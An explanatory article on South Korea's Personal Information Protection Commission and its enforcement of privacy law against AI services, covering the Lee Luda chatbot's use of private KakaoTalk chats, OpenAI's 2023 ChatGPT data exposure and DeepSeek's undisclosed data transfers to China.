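# South Korea's privacy regulator and AI: the Lee Luda, OpenAI and DeepSeek cases

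## The commission and the law it enforces

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) is South Korea's privacy regulator. It enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) of 2011, a general law on how companies and public bodies may handle data about people. Its three best-known AI cases concern Scatter Lab's chatbot Lee Luda in 2021, OpenAI's exposure of ChatGPT users' data in 2023 and the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. South Korea had no AI law in force during these cases, but the commission could act under PIPA, which covers every kind of "processing" of personal information, from collection to destruction, whatever the technology. That includes chatbots, which are trained on text that people have written and take in more from their users. The AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026 and enforced by the science ministry, puts safety and transparency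 duties on AI providers. It relies on PIPA for personal information, as the law firm Kim & Chang explains in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

South Korea introduced its first privacy rules in the mid-1990s, with separate regimes for the public sector, information and communications, and finance, according to a reform notice from the commission, PIPC (2026). The official bilingual edition of the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023) dates the general law to 29 March 2011. Online services kept separate rules under the Network Act until 5 August 2020, when a reform of three data laws took effect. Shin & Kim's *개인정보 보호법 제2차 개정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2023), a law-firm note on the amendment that followed, says the 2020 reform moved privacy work to the commission and merged the online-service rules into the Act.

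The same reform made the commission a central administrative agency under the Prime Minister. The *Personal Information Protection Act* (2020), the text then in force, exempts the commission's investigations from the Prime Minister's general power to direct agencies. The commission has nine members, who serve three-year terms, renewable once, and may not belong to a political party. The Prime Minister proposes the chair and vice-chair, the chair proposes two more members, the President's party recommends two and other parties recommend three. Yoon Jong-in chaired the commission during the Lee Luda investigation, and Song Kyung-hee chairs it now.

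### Consent, purpose and kinds of data

The Act places its duties on the controller, the company or body that decides how to process personal information. Information is personal if it identifies a living individual, alone or when someone can easily combine it with other information. Whether combining it is easy depends on the time, cost and technology required. A chat log without a name may therefore still be personal information if the messages mention a workplace, a street and a birthday.

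A controller needs a legal basis to collect such data. Article 15 lists consent first, and the other bases include a duty under another law, a contract with the person, and an interest of the controller that is "manifestly superior" to the person's rights. Online services normally relied on consent until 2023, because a special article required it for collecting users' data. An amendment that year deleted most of the special rules for these services.

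When asking for consent, a controller must tell people the purpose, the items of data, how long it will keep them, that they may refuse, and any disadvantage of refusing. It must also present each matter separately. In its reform notice, PIPC described "consent fatigue" among people who face repeated prompts and long privacy policies, and warned that AI agents might need new consent whenever they connect to one another or to outside tools. It plans to announce a reform by the end of 2026.

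A valid consent covers only the purpose that the controller named, a rule known as purpose limitation. Any other use needs new consent or another legal basis. Under the 2020 text, online services could rely only on additional consent or a special provision in another law for such uses. The Act also contains a less strict rule, which allows use without consent "within the scope reasonably related" to the original purpose, taking into account any disadvantage to the person and safeguards such as encryption. Purpose limitation is the difficult part of the law for AI developers, because they often already hold data collected to run a service, and training a model is a further use. A central question in the Lee Luda case was whether the users' original consent covered training.

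A controller needs separate consent, or a statute that permits the processing, to handle sensitive information or unique identification information. Sensitive information includes beliefs, political opinions, union membership, health and sex life. Chambers also lists genetic data, criminal history, race and biometric data used for identification. Unique identification information means official numbers such as those on passports and driving licences. Consent alone is not enough to process resident registration numbers, which the state assigns to individuals. For children under 14, a parent or other legal representative must consent, and the controller may ask the child directly only for the minimum information it needs to contact that adult.

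The Act also distinguishes pseudonymised from anonymised data. Pseudonymised data cannot identify a person without additional information. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes and keep the key elsewhere. The coded records remain personal information because the key exists. Data are anonymised if nobody could identify the person even with other information, given reasonable time, cost and technology, according to Shin & Kim's *「個人情報保護法施行令」の一部改正案の立法予告* (2022). The Act does not apply to anonymised data.

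The Act still covers pseudonymised information, but a controller may process it without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. "Scientific research" includes technological development and privately funded research, so companies can rely on this exemption as well as universities. Controllers must separately store the key needed to re-identify people, and nobody may process the data in order to identify someone. If processing accidentally reveals someone's identity, the controller must stop and destroy the information. Only a designated institution may combine pseudonymised data from different controllers. People's ordinary rights to see or correct their data, or to stop its processing, do not apply to pseudonymised information.

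That exemption has not satisfied AI developers. According to Shin & Kim's *｢개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026), industry complained that models often perform too poorly when trained on anonymised or pseudonymised video, voice recordings or images. The AI special provisions, which the National Assembly passed in August 2026, are a response to this complaint.

### From recommendations to criminal referral

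English accounts of Korean privacy cases use the word "fine" for two different sanctions. The larger, *gwajinggeum*, is a penalty surcharge, usually tied to revenue. The smaller, *gwataeryo*, is an administrative fine with a fixed maximum. In its English releases, the commission calls the first an "administrative fine" and the second a "fine", while newspapers tend to call both fines.

Recommendations are the commission's mildest measure. It made corrective recommendations to DeepSeek after a preliminary inspection, a review that can begin before anyone has established a complaint or breach. Under the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), a company that accepts such a recommendation is in the same legal position as one under a corrective order. If a company refuses, the commission may open a formal inspection.

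A corrective order is binding from the start and can require a company to end a violation, temporarily suspend processing or take other protective steps. The commission may also publish the outcome, and since 2023 it has been able to order the company to do the same.

The 2020 text sets maximum administrative fines of 10 million to 50 million won for breaches of specific duties. The 50 million won maximum applies to collecting data without a legal basis and to failing to obtain a parent's consent for a child. The maximum is 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order, for weak security, and for an online service's failure to report a breach within 24 hours. In 2023 the commission found that OpenAI had broken the 24-hour rule. The limit is now 72 hours.

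The more severe measures are the penalty surcharge and, for suspected crimes, referral to investigators. The commission cannot prosecute. The 2020 text allows up to five years in prison, or a criminal fine of up to 50 million won, for using personal information beyond its purpose, and up to two years in prison for security failures that lead to a leak. The Asia Business Daily's *3% Fine on Sales for Personal Data Breach* reported that these penalties fell mainly on individual officers and that the 2023 amendment shifted the emphasis to economic sanctions on companies.

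Yoon Jong-in, then the commission's chair, had defended that shift in March 2021, while the Lee Luda investigation was still open. Jo's *Increased Penalties for Violating Companies Reflect Overseas Cases* quotes him as saying that the commission meant to target intentional and repeated violations, not simple mistakes. Industry opposed the higher ceiling, and Yoon answered that the European Union could already fine a company 4% of its global sales.

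### How high the surcharge can go

The ceiling has changed twice since the Lee Luda case, and the revenue base matters as much as the percentage.

| In force | Ceiling on the penalty surcharge | AI cases from the period |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 to September 2023 | 3% of revenue related to the violation (online services) | Lee Luda, OpenAI |
| Since September 2023 | 3% of total revenue, less revenue unrelated to the violation | DeepSeek |
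| Since 11 September 2026, for listed serious cases | 10% of total revenue | None of the three |

The first two rows differ mainly in who must prove which revenue counts. Suppose a company has total revenue of 100 billion won, of which 2 billion comes from the service that broke the law. Under the old rule, the ceiling was 3% of 2 billion, or 60 million won. The 2023 rule starts from the whole 100 billion, so the ceiling is 3 billion unless the company shows that the other 98 billion had nothing to do with the violation. If it succeeds, the ceiling falls back to 60 million. Chambers attributes the recent growth in surcharges to this change in the burden of proof.

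The 2023 amendment also extended the general surcharge from online services to all controllers. For a company that has no revenue, or whose revenue the commission cannot calculate, the maximum surcharge rose from 400 million to 2 billion won. This limit matters for young AI companies, which may hold a lot of personal data before they sell anything.

The enforcement decree used to base the penalty ceiling on average revenue over the three business years before the violation, as Prighter's *Criteria for Calculation of Penalty Surcharges* sets out. Since 19 May 2026, the base has been the higher of that average and the previous year's revenue, according to Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 「예방 중심 개인정보 관리체계 전환 계획」 발표* (2026). Earlier years of lower revenue therefore no longer reduce a fast-growing company's ceiling.

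The National Assembly adopted the 10% ceiling on 12 February 2026, with effect from 11 September (Digital Policy Alert, *Personal Information Protection Act (Act No. 21445) entered into force*, 2026). The ceiling applies to repeated violations within three years and to violations that harm ten million people or more, in both cases only if there was intent or gross negligence (Ko, Kim and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). It also applies when a data breach happens because a company did not carry out a corrective order, as 방 (2026) reported from the commission's briefing in *700~800명 지정CPO들 '권한' 강화...CEO는 '책임' 강화*. Everything else stays under the 3% ceiling, including a first offence by a small chatbot company.

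The new decree also changes how fines below the ceiling are calculated. Earlier investment in privacy protection can reduce the base amount by up to 40%, and a fast response to an incident can also earn a reduction of up to 40%. The increase for repeat offenders now reaches 80% for three or more earlier violations, up from a maximum of 30%.

### What ordinary data breaches cost

The commission's case against Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app, is a useful comparison for the AI cases. In May 2024 the commission imposed a surcharge of 15.1 billion won on Kakao, then the highest for a domestic company, over a leak from its open chat rooms. The Korea Times' *Kakao fined record $11 mil* (2024) reported that at least 65,710 users were affected. The commission found that Kakao had not encrypted users' temporary IDs, which let hackers work out each user's serial number. Kakao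 replied that the IDs contained no personal information.

Kakao challenged the surcharge, but the Seoul Administrative Court upheld it on 15 January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Loses Lawsuit Challenging Fine for 'Personal Information Leak'*. The judges noted that Kakao had begun encrypting IDs in newly created rooms in August 2020, so it knew of the risk or should have known. The appeal opened at the Seoul High Court on 3 September 2026. Kakao argued that nothing leaked from its systems, because hackers had produced the identifying information by combining separate identifiers outside its control (Lee, 2026, *Kakao takes 'no leak' argument to South Korea's high court*). The commission answered that a leak has occurred once outsiders hold the information, whatever technical method they used to obtain it. The dispute concerns the definition of personal information and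 how much responsibility a company bears when its data identify people only in combination.

Later surcharges have been much larger than Kakao's. In 2025 the commission imposed one of 134.8 billion won on SK Telecom, a mobile carrier (Digital Today, 2026). In June 2026 it imposed the current record, 624.7 billion won, on the online retailer Coupang. Reuters calculated that this was 1.4% of the company's 2025 revenue (*South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty*, 2026).

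Of the Coupang total, the commission imposed 423.58 billion won for a breach that involved more than 33.7 million customers and 201.16 billion won for collecting data on people's online activity without authorisation. The second penalty is closer to the AI cases because it was for how the company gathered data and did not depend on a leak.

The surcharge for the breach comes to about 12,600 won per affected person, compared with roughly 230,000 won for Kakao. The number of victims is a poor predictor of the surcharge. The maximum depends on revenue, so a start-up and a national retailer can owe very different sums for similar violations.

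Companies are increasingly challenging these decisions in court. Chambers counts three lawsuits disputing 61.1 billion won in 2024 and seven disputing 167.4 billion won in 2025, up to November. Coupang has since filed its own. *Court rejects Coupang's request to suspend execution of breach-related penalty* (Yoon, 2026) reported that on 5 November 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court suspended the commission's corrective orders against the company for 30 days. The court refused to suspend the surcharge for the breach, reasoning that money can be paid back. It had not yet set a date for the first hearing in the main lawsuit.

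## The Lee Luda chatbot: private messages as training data

Lee Luda, also romanised as Iruda, was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female college student. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It sounded like a young Korean woman because its replies were sentences that young Korean women had written in private chats, which Scatter Lab had collected through two older apps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, this was the first time the commission sanctioned an AI company over its handling of personal information.

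### From the apps to the chatbot

The two apps, Text At and Science of Love, analysed relationships using conversations that users exported from KakaoTalk and uploaded. Science of Love estimated how the other person felt from signs such as how quickly they answered and who usually wrote first. Users paid a few dollars for each analysis, and the conversations they most wanted to understand were often intimate.

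Between February 2020 and January 2021, Scatter Lab also used these conversations to build and run Lee Luda. It trained the chatbot's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, mobile numbers and addresses in them. Separately, it put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a reply database. Unlike most current chatbots, which compose their answers word by word, Lee Luda replied to users by selecting a sentence from this database.

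Training and reply selection therefore carry different risks. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit patterns in text. Most individual messages leave no recoverable copy, but some do. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate that at least 0.1% of sampled outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were copied word for word from its training data. This can happen even when nobody is trying to extract anything, and larger models memorise more. A developer can't easily predict which messages will resurface, or remove one person's contribution without retraining the model.

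A chatbot that answers from a reply database exposes private messages by design, since every answer is a message somebody wrote in private. A stranger, or a friend of the writer, may be able to tell whose it is. But the developer can find and delete a stored sentence at any time.

Researchers often cite Lee Luda as an example of the first risk. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) lists it among systems that unexpectedly reveal their training data, because it exposed names, nicknames and home addresses. But the chatbot picked its answers from stored messages, so those details more likely came from the reply database than from memorisation.

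The chats also contained messages from people who had never used either app. Only the person who uploaded a conversation saw Scatter Lab's terms, and better wording would not have solved this, because one participant cannot normally consent for another. The figure of 600,000 counts only users, and every conversation had at least one other participant, so Scatter Lab probably held messages from many more people. In January 2021, Cho named the missing consent of these chat partners as a key issue in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. Newspapers did not include it among the violations they listed after the commission's decision in April.

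### Hateful replies and leaked chats

Lee Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. The first complaints were about its language. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* reports that the chatbot made sexual comments and called lesbians "disgusting" and "creepy". Users also reported racist remarks and insults against disabled people. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021.

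The Act gave the commission no authority over these replies, because a slur against a whole group does not identify any individual. But the two scandals had a common origin. Scatter Lab said the chatbot had learned its offensive language from the original messages, not from its new users.

The privacy complaints followed within days. Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* reported on 10 January that Science of Love users believed their conversations had leaked. The commission opened an investigation on 12 January, and the next day its staff visited Scatter Lab's office with the Korea Internet & Security Agency.

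Scatter Lab apologised late that evening. Cho reported that the company admitted publishing poorly anonymised test data on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Users wanted it to destroy all the KakaoTalk data, but it offered to delete the data of users who asked. It maintained that there was "no legal issue" with the consent it had obtained.

Science of Love had told people that they agreed to its privacy policy by logging in. Four civic groups argued that this broke the Act's requirement to obtain consent for each item separately, according to Choi's *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*. When three of them filed a complaint with the commission the following week, they also blamed the government for revising the law to promote a "big data industry". By then, about 400 people had joined a lawsuit against the company, as The Korea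 Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021) reported.

### The decision of 28 April 2021

The commission took about 100 days to decide. It consulted companies, lawyers, academics and civic groups, and its chair, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed. The commission found eight violations of the Act.

The commission's most important finding was that users had not validly consented to the use of their chats in Lee Luda. The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love listed "new service development" among the purposes for which Scatter Lab collected data, and the company treated every login as consent to the policy. Park (2021) explains the commission's reasoning in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, a note in a Korean law journal. It was hard to say that users had agreed to a new service that might reveal their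 conversations to other people. The phrase "new service development" did not let them foresee a chatbot, and they risked harm that they could not predict. The commission therefore concluded that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them.

Not all of these reasons apply equally to both uses of the data. The danger of revealing conversations to others was greatest with the reply database, so a company that only trained a model could argue that its users faced less exposure. It would have a harder time arguing that users could foresee the training, because someone who uploads a chat for relationship advice has no more reason to expect model training than a reply database. The decision does not settle how specific a clause must be, for example whether "training conversational AI" would have been enough.

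Park, a partner at a law firm, explains that companies write such vague clauses because they often think of a use for their data long after collecting it, when it is difficult to ask everyone for consent again. The Lee Luda decision made such broad wording risky.

The GitHub finding involved far fewer messages but a much wider audience. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab published 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub alongside its AI models. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 city district or neighbourhood names, as well as people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. The company said its automatic filter had missed some real names. Under Article 28-2(2), a controller that gives pseudonymised information to a third party may not include details that could identify someone. Anyone who visited the page was a third party. An acquaintance might recognise someone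 from a first name, a neighbourhood and a relationship, though most visitors would not.

The commission also found that Scatter Lab had collected data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) lists 48,000 children for Text At, 120,000 for Science of Love and 39,000 for Lee Luda. The company had set no age limit for the two apps. After the decision, it said it would restrict its services for children under 14.

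Other violations had little to do with AI. Scatter Lab had processed information about users' sex lives without separate consent. It had also kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and had neither destroyed nor separately stored the data of people inactive for over a year, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Keeping this data still mattered for the chatbot, because a company that never deletes old chats has more of them to train a model on.

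The commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900), made up of a penalty surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won. It also issued corrective orders, which Scatter Lab said it would carry out. The surcharge, which was subject to the revenue-based ceiling, came to about 93 won for each of the 600,000 users, a tiny fraction of the per-user rate in the later Kakao case.

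### Did the training count as scientific research?

Scatter Lab's second defence was the Act's exemption for scientific research with pseudonymised data. The company argued that it had pseudonymised the messages sufficiently and that training a chatbot was research. If both points were right, it did not need consent for the training, and the vague wording of its privacy policies would not have mattered.

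The argument had some support in the law. Shin & Kim advised clients in May 2021 that the Act permits pseudonymisation for developing new services, and suggested that companies consider it for chats, recordings and images. Scatter Lab's problem was the state of its data.

The commission found that the company had done nothing to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. The messages were therefore not pseudonymised, so the exemption could not apply, whether or not the training was research. Shin & Kim report that the commission treated the sharing of unpseudonymised chats through the reply database as a separate violation. This use is also harder to describe as research, because the database supplied the chatbot's replies in a service that was already open to the public. The commission treated the messages as pseudonymised information only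 in the GitHub finding, and there Scatter Lab had broken the rule against passing on identifying details.

Park raises a practical objection to a strict reading of the exemption. Personal details in a table are in labelled columns, but in a chat they can appear anywhere, including in nicknames, jokes or directions to a flat. Finding and removing them all is nearly impossible, and a company can't be sure how much it must remove to satisfy the regulator. Park suggests that the law should not punish a company for details it missed without intent or gross negligence. This is a reasonable concern for developers who seriously try to remove personal details, but the proposal would have done little to excuse Scatter Lab's training data, given the finding that the company had not tried.

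Scatter Lab raised the same defence in the users' lawsuit, but the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users on 12 June 2025. The court found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. It rejected the claims that the data were sufficiently pseudonymised and that the training was scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

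Losing on either point would have been enough to deny Scatter Lab the exemption, but the consequences for other developers depend on which point is upheld on appeal. If the only problem was poor pseudonymisation, a company with better filters could still train a commercial chatbot on old chats without consent. If training a commercial chatbot does not count as research, the company needs consent or another legal basis, however good its filters are.

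The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person. At the highest rate, 259 plaintiffs would together receive more than the commission's whole sanction. A company with low revenue that uses the data of hundreds of thousands of people may lose more to lawsuits than to a revenue-based surcharge, if enough of them sue. Scatter Lab had appealed by July 2025 (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). The appeal court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

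### What should happen to the model?

A company that pays a surcharge and deletes the data as ordered may still have the model it wanted, already trained on that data. The model may also have memorised some of the messages. Destroying the model solves both problems, but everything else it learned is lost too.

In January 2021, Scatter Lab planned to destroy Lee Luda's model and its database of 100 million messages once the investigation was over. The people suing the company asked the court to preserve that database and the full collection of KakaoTalk chats because they feared they could not prove their losses without them (Kang, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*). Immediate deletion can thus harm the people it is meant to protect, and a regulator may need to have a copy secured as evidence first.

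News reports of the April decision mention corrective orders but no order to destroy the model. Scatter Lab does not appear to have publicly confirmed that it carried out its plan. The company had already withdrawn the chatbot, which may have made an order to destroy the model seem less urgent.

The commission went further in January 2025, when it ordered Alipay, a Chinese-owned payment company, to destroy a scoring model. Apple used the model's scores to judge whether customers had enough money to pay for their App Store purchases. KakaoPay, a Korean payment service, had sent Alipay its users' data in 2018 to build the model, and then sent data every day from June 2019 to May 2024. About 40 million people were affected, including many who did not use Apple's services. The commission imposed surcharges of 5.97 billion won on KakaoPay and 2.4 billion won on Apple, while Alipay received only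 the order. PIPC (2025) justified the order by saying that the model was built with data that KakaoPay had unlawfully provided and sent abroad, and that destroying it would address the "root cause" of the violations.

IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an opinion article by the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, contrasts the Lee Luda decision, which confirmed that the Act applies to training data, with the Alipay order to destroy the model itself, the asset a developer hopes to earn money from. Min notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has occasionally required the same, whereas European regulators have concentrated on the underlying data. The comparison with Lee Luda is limited because Alipay's model had one narrow task, which was to score the same people whose data KakaoPay had sent without their consent. Every new score would have continued the violation. A language model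 has many possible uses, most of which do not involve the people in its training data, so its developer would have a stronger argument that destruction is excessive.

KakaoPay challenged the sanctions against it and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on 11 June 2026. Its users had consented to identification, authentication and bill settlement. The judges held that this was not specific and clear consent to transferring their data or calculating the scores, as Sung (2026) reported in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*. This reasoning is close to the commission's view of "new service development" five years earlier, that people who agree to a service have not thereby agreed to a model built from their data. The suit did not concern the order against Alipay, so the commission's power to have a model destroyed remains largely untested in court. The August 2026 amendment will not resolve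 the issue, because it covers only "lawfully collected" data, according to MLex's *South Korea creates new legal pathway for personal-data use in AI development*.

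## OpenAI and DeepSeek: a data exposure and a suspended app

Unlike Scatter Lab, OpenAI and DeepSeek served Korean users from abroad, and the commission dealt with both mainly through recommendations. The only known financial penalty in the two cases is a fine of 3.6 million won for a late report.

### A caching bug and a late report

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT began showing some users other people's data. OpenAI took the service offline that day and published an explanation later that week. It traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected its server to a cache. The cache stored user information for fast access, so the server didn't have to check the main database for every request.

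Requests to the cache shared a pool of connections. Normally, a request went out on one connection, the answer came back on it, and the connection returned to the pool. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection and went to the next request that used it. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but if the leftover data matched the expected type, one user saw another's details. At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a change to its server that accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests.

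For the next nine hours, from 5 p.m. to 2 a.m. Korean time, some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could see another subscriber's name, email address and payment address, along with the type, last four digits and expiry date of a credit card. The details could appear on the subscription management page, and some confirmation emails with partial card details went to the wrong people. Full card numbers did not leak. OpenAI estimated that the bug might have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active in those hours. Some users also saw titles from other people's chat histories.

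The commission opened an investigation on its own initiative that month and found 687 Korean users among those affected. On 27 July, it announced an administrative fine for OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities within 24 hours of discovering the leak. The fine was about an eighth of the maximum for late reporting. The Korea Times' headline, *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users*, attributes the fine to the exposure instead.

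The commission did not penalise OpenAI for its security. Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports that, after meetings with technical experts, the commission concluded that the company had not neglected the protective measures generally expected of it, because the cause was an unknown bug in open-source software. A leak therefore does not by itself prove a breach of the security duty. Kakao lost on this point because the court found that it knew or should have known of its weakness. One argument against OpenAI is that its own server change set off the surge, and that it added checks that cached data matched the user requesting it only afterwards. The commission's reported reasoning does not address this.

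The commission recommended that OpenAI inspect its systems, prevent a recurrence, comply with the Act and cooperate with future inspections. It had also noticed problems unrelated to the bug. The privacy policy was only in English, sign-up had no separate consent step, and OpenAI had not clearly named a domestic representative or explained how it destroyed data. OpenAI barred only children under 13, although the Act also requires parental consent for 13-year-olds. OpenAI replied that it was new to running a global service and would work with the commission to comply with the amended Act, which was due to take effect that September.

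Scatter Lab had also treated a login as consent, and the commission penalised it. On the same day as its milder response to OpenAI, the commission announced a penalty of 7.4 billion won against Meta for collecting personal information for targeted advertising without consent, so foreign ownership alone does not explain the difference. The commission began investigating OpenAI after a leak and found the consent problems incidentally, in a service only months old.

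### Inspecting AI services before a breach

Along with the fine, the commission announced preliminary inspections of major AI services in South Korea and abroad. Article 63-2 of the Act gives it this power. According to Prighter's English text of the article, *Preliminary Fact-Finding Inspections*, the commission may inspect a controller that is highly susceptible to a breach and whose weak points need checking in advance.

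The first round ran from November 2023 to 27 March 2024 and ended with recommendations to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, the Korean search company Naver and the Korean start-up Wrtn (MLex, *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures*, 2024). The commission found that the companies generally met the Act's basic requirements. Its main concern was training data collected from the internet, which could include resident registration numbers and credit card numbers. OpenAI, Google and Meta did too little to remove these before training. The commission offered to send developers the addresses of web pages that exposed Koreans' personal information so that developers could exclude those pages.

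It also found that companies employed people to read users' conversations and correct the chatbot's answers, which served as training material. Users had little way of knowing this and might enter private details or paste whole emails. Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Company Employees See My Conversations with the Chatbot?* reports that the commission recommended clear notices about human review, easier ways for users to delete what they had entered, and a process for fixing vulnerabilities quickly.

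A second round, in June 2024, covered services built for particular tasks. SK Telecom kept no access logs for the system that stored text files of calls from its call-summary assistant, so it could not check who had opened them. Snow, which makes AI profile pictures, had not adequately reviewed outside software components that might send data elsewhere. The translation company DeepL had not clearly disclosed that it trained on users' text and that people reviewed it, but it corrected this during the inspection and received no recommendation. Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators* reported that the commission found no violations in how VUNO, which analyses medical images, collected and processed data.

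### Who stopped the DeepSeek downloads?

DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. On 31 January the commission sent DeepSeek's headquarters questions about how it collected and processed personal information. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of regulators' responses, reports that the commission made contact by email because the company had no representative in the country. The commission also sought the company's cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*.

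DeepSeek named a domestic agent on 10 February and admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law when launching worldwide. At 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February, its app disappeared from the Korean app stores, but people who already had it could keep using it, and the website remained open to everyone. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025) reported that the commission advised these users not to enter personal information.

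Accounts differ on who decided to suspend the DeepSeek app. OECD's *South Korea blocks AI chatbot DeepSeek over data privacy concerns* (2025), an AI-generated summary, describes the commission as "ordering" a block. In a statement of 17 February, quoted by Fortune (2025), the commission said it had "recommended" a temporary suspension and DeepSeek had "accepted". In April, Nam Seok, the official in charge of the investigation, said the halt was voluntary and not a measure by the commission.

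The February statement is the most informative of the three. DeepSeek made the decision, but the commission had proposed it while preparing to inspect the company. Nam's description is legally correct, because the commission had issued no order, but it leaves out the pressure DeepSeek was under.

### Where the prompts went

The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. The most sensitive transfers went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Volcano received the full text of users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps.

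DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app's interface. It described Volcano as a separate legal entity from ByteDance and promised that the data would not be used for marketing. The commission replied that none of this required sending entire prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). It had therefore kept sending existing users' prompts for almost eight weeks after downloads were halted.

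The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* reports that the estimate was based on about 50,000 daily users over one month. If the commission multiplied 50,000 by 30 to get this figure, it counted each everyday user 30 times, and the number of different people was probably much lower. However, a one-month estimate omits people who kept using the service after 15 February.

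DeepSeek also trained its models on users' prompts, and users could not refuse until 17 March. Its privacy policy mentioned only providing and improving the service, which the commission considered insufficient notice. The commission had rejected Scatter Lab's phrase "new service development" for a similar reason, but this time the remedy was only an opt-out, so DeepSeek can train on prompts unless the user objects.

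DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English. It omitted the procedure for destroying data, the security measures and the contact details of a privacy officer. It also listed "keystroke patterns and rhythms" among the data collected. DeepSeek said it had written this before deciding what to collect and had never collected such data. DeepSeek claimed to exclude children under 14 but did not check anyone's age at sign-up. It added an age check during the inspection and submitted a Korean policy on 28 March.

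China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the "specific situation". Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, added that China "has never and will never" require companies to collect or store data illegally, according to an AFP report carried by ABS-CBN, *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* (2025). The Personal Information Protection Commission met the Chinese government on 28 May to call for safe management of personal data, according to the commission's *Latest Photo News*.

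### Recommendations and later checks

The commission issued corrective recommendations, which it uses for clear violations, telling DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for overseas transfers, immediately destroy the prompts held by Volcano and publish its policy in Korean. It also issued improvement recommendations, which it uses when a violation is less certain. These were to follow the safeguards that the commission had recommended to AI companies in 2024, find and delete any children's data, strengthen security and appoint a domestic representative, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* reported.

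DeepSeek had ten days to accept the corrective recommendations and 60 days to report its progress. If accepted, the recommendations would bind the company like a corrective order.

The app returned to stores on 28 April. DeepSeek's new Korean policy disclosed the four foreign recipients and told users that they could refuse the transfers. One of the commission's most urgent demands was that DeepSeek delete the prompts held at Volcano, but a commission official said that nobody had yet verified the deletion, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

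The commission does not appear to have imposed a surcharge or fine on DeepSeek. In July 2024 it had ordered AliExpress, a Chinese shopping platform, to pay 1.97 billion won for sending Korean customers' details to foreign sellers without telling them, according to IAPP. DeepSeek had also sent data abroad without proper notice or consent, but its case went through a preliminary inspection, which normally ends in recommendations. That choice of procedure did much to determine the outcome, which let DeepSeek correct its violations at little cost.

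The commission promised at least two follow-up checks, but there is little public evidence of the results. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. It cites the final round of a competition for good administrative practice, which is weak evidence that anyone confirmed the deletion. In December 2025 the commission announced that companies had carried out, or submitted plans for, 103 of the 108 measures due in the first half of the year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) does not name DeepSeek among its examples.

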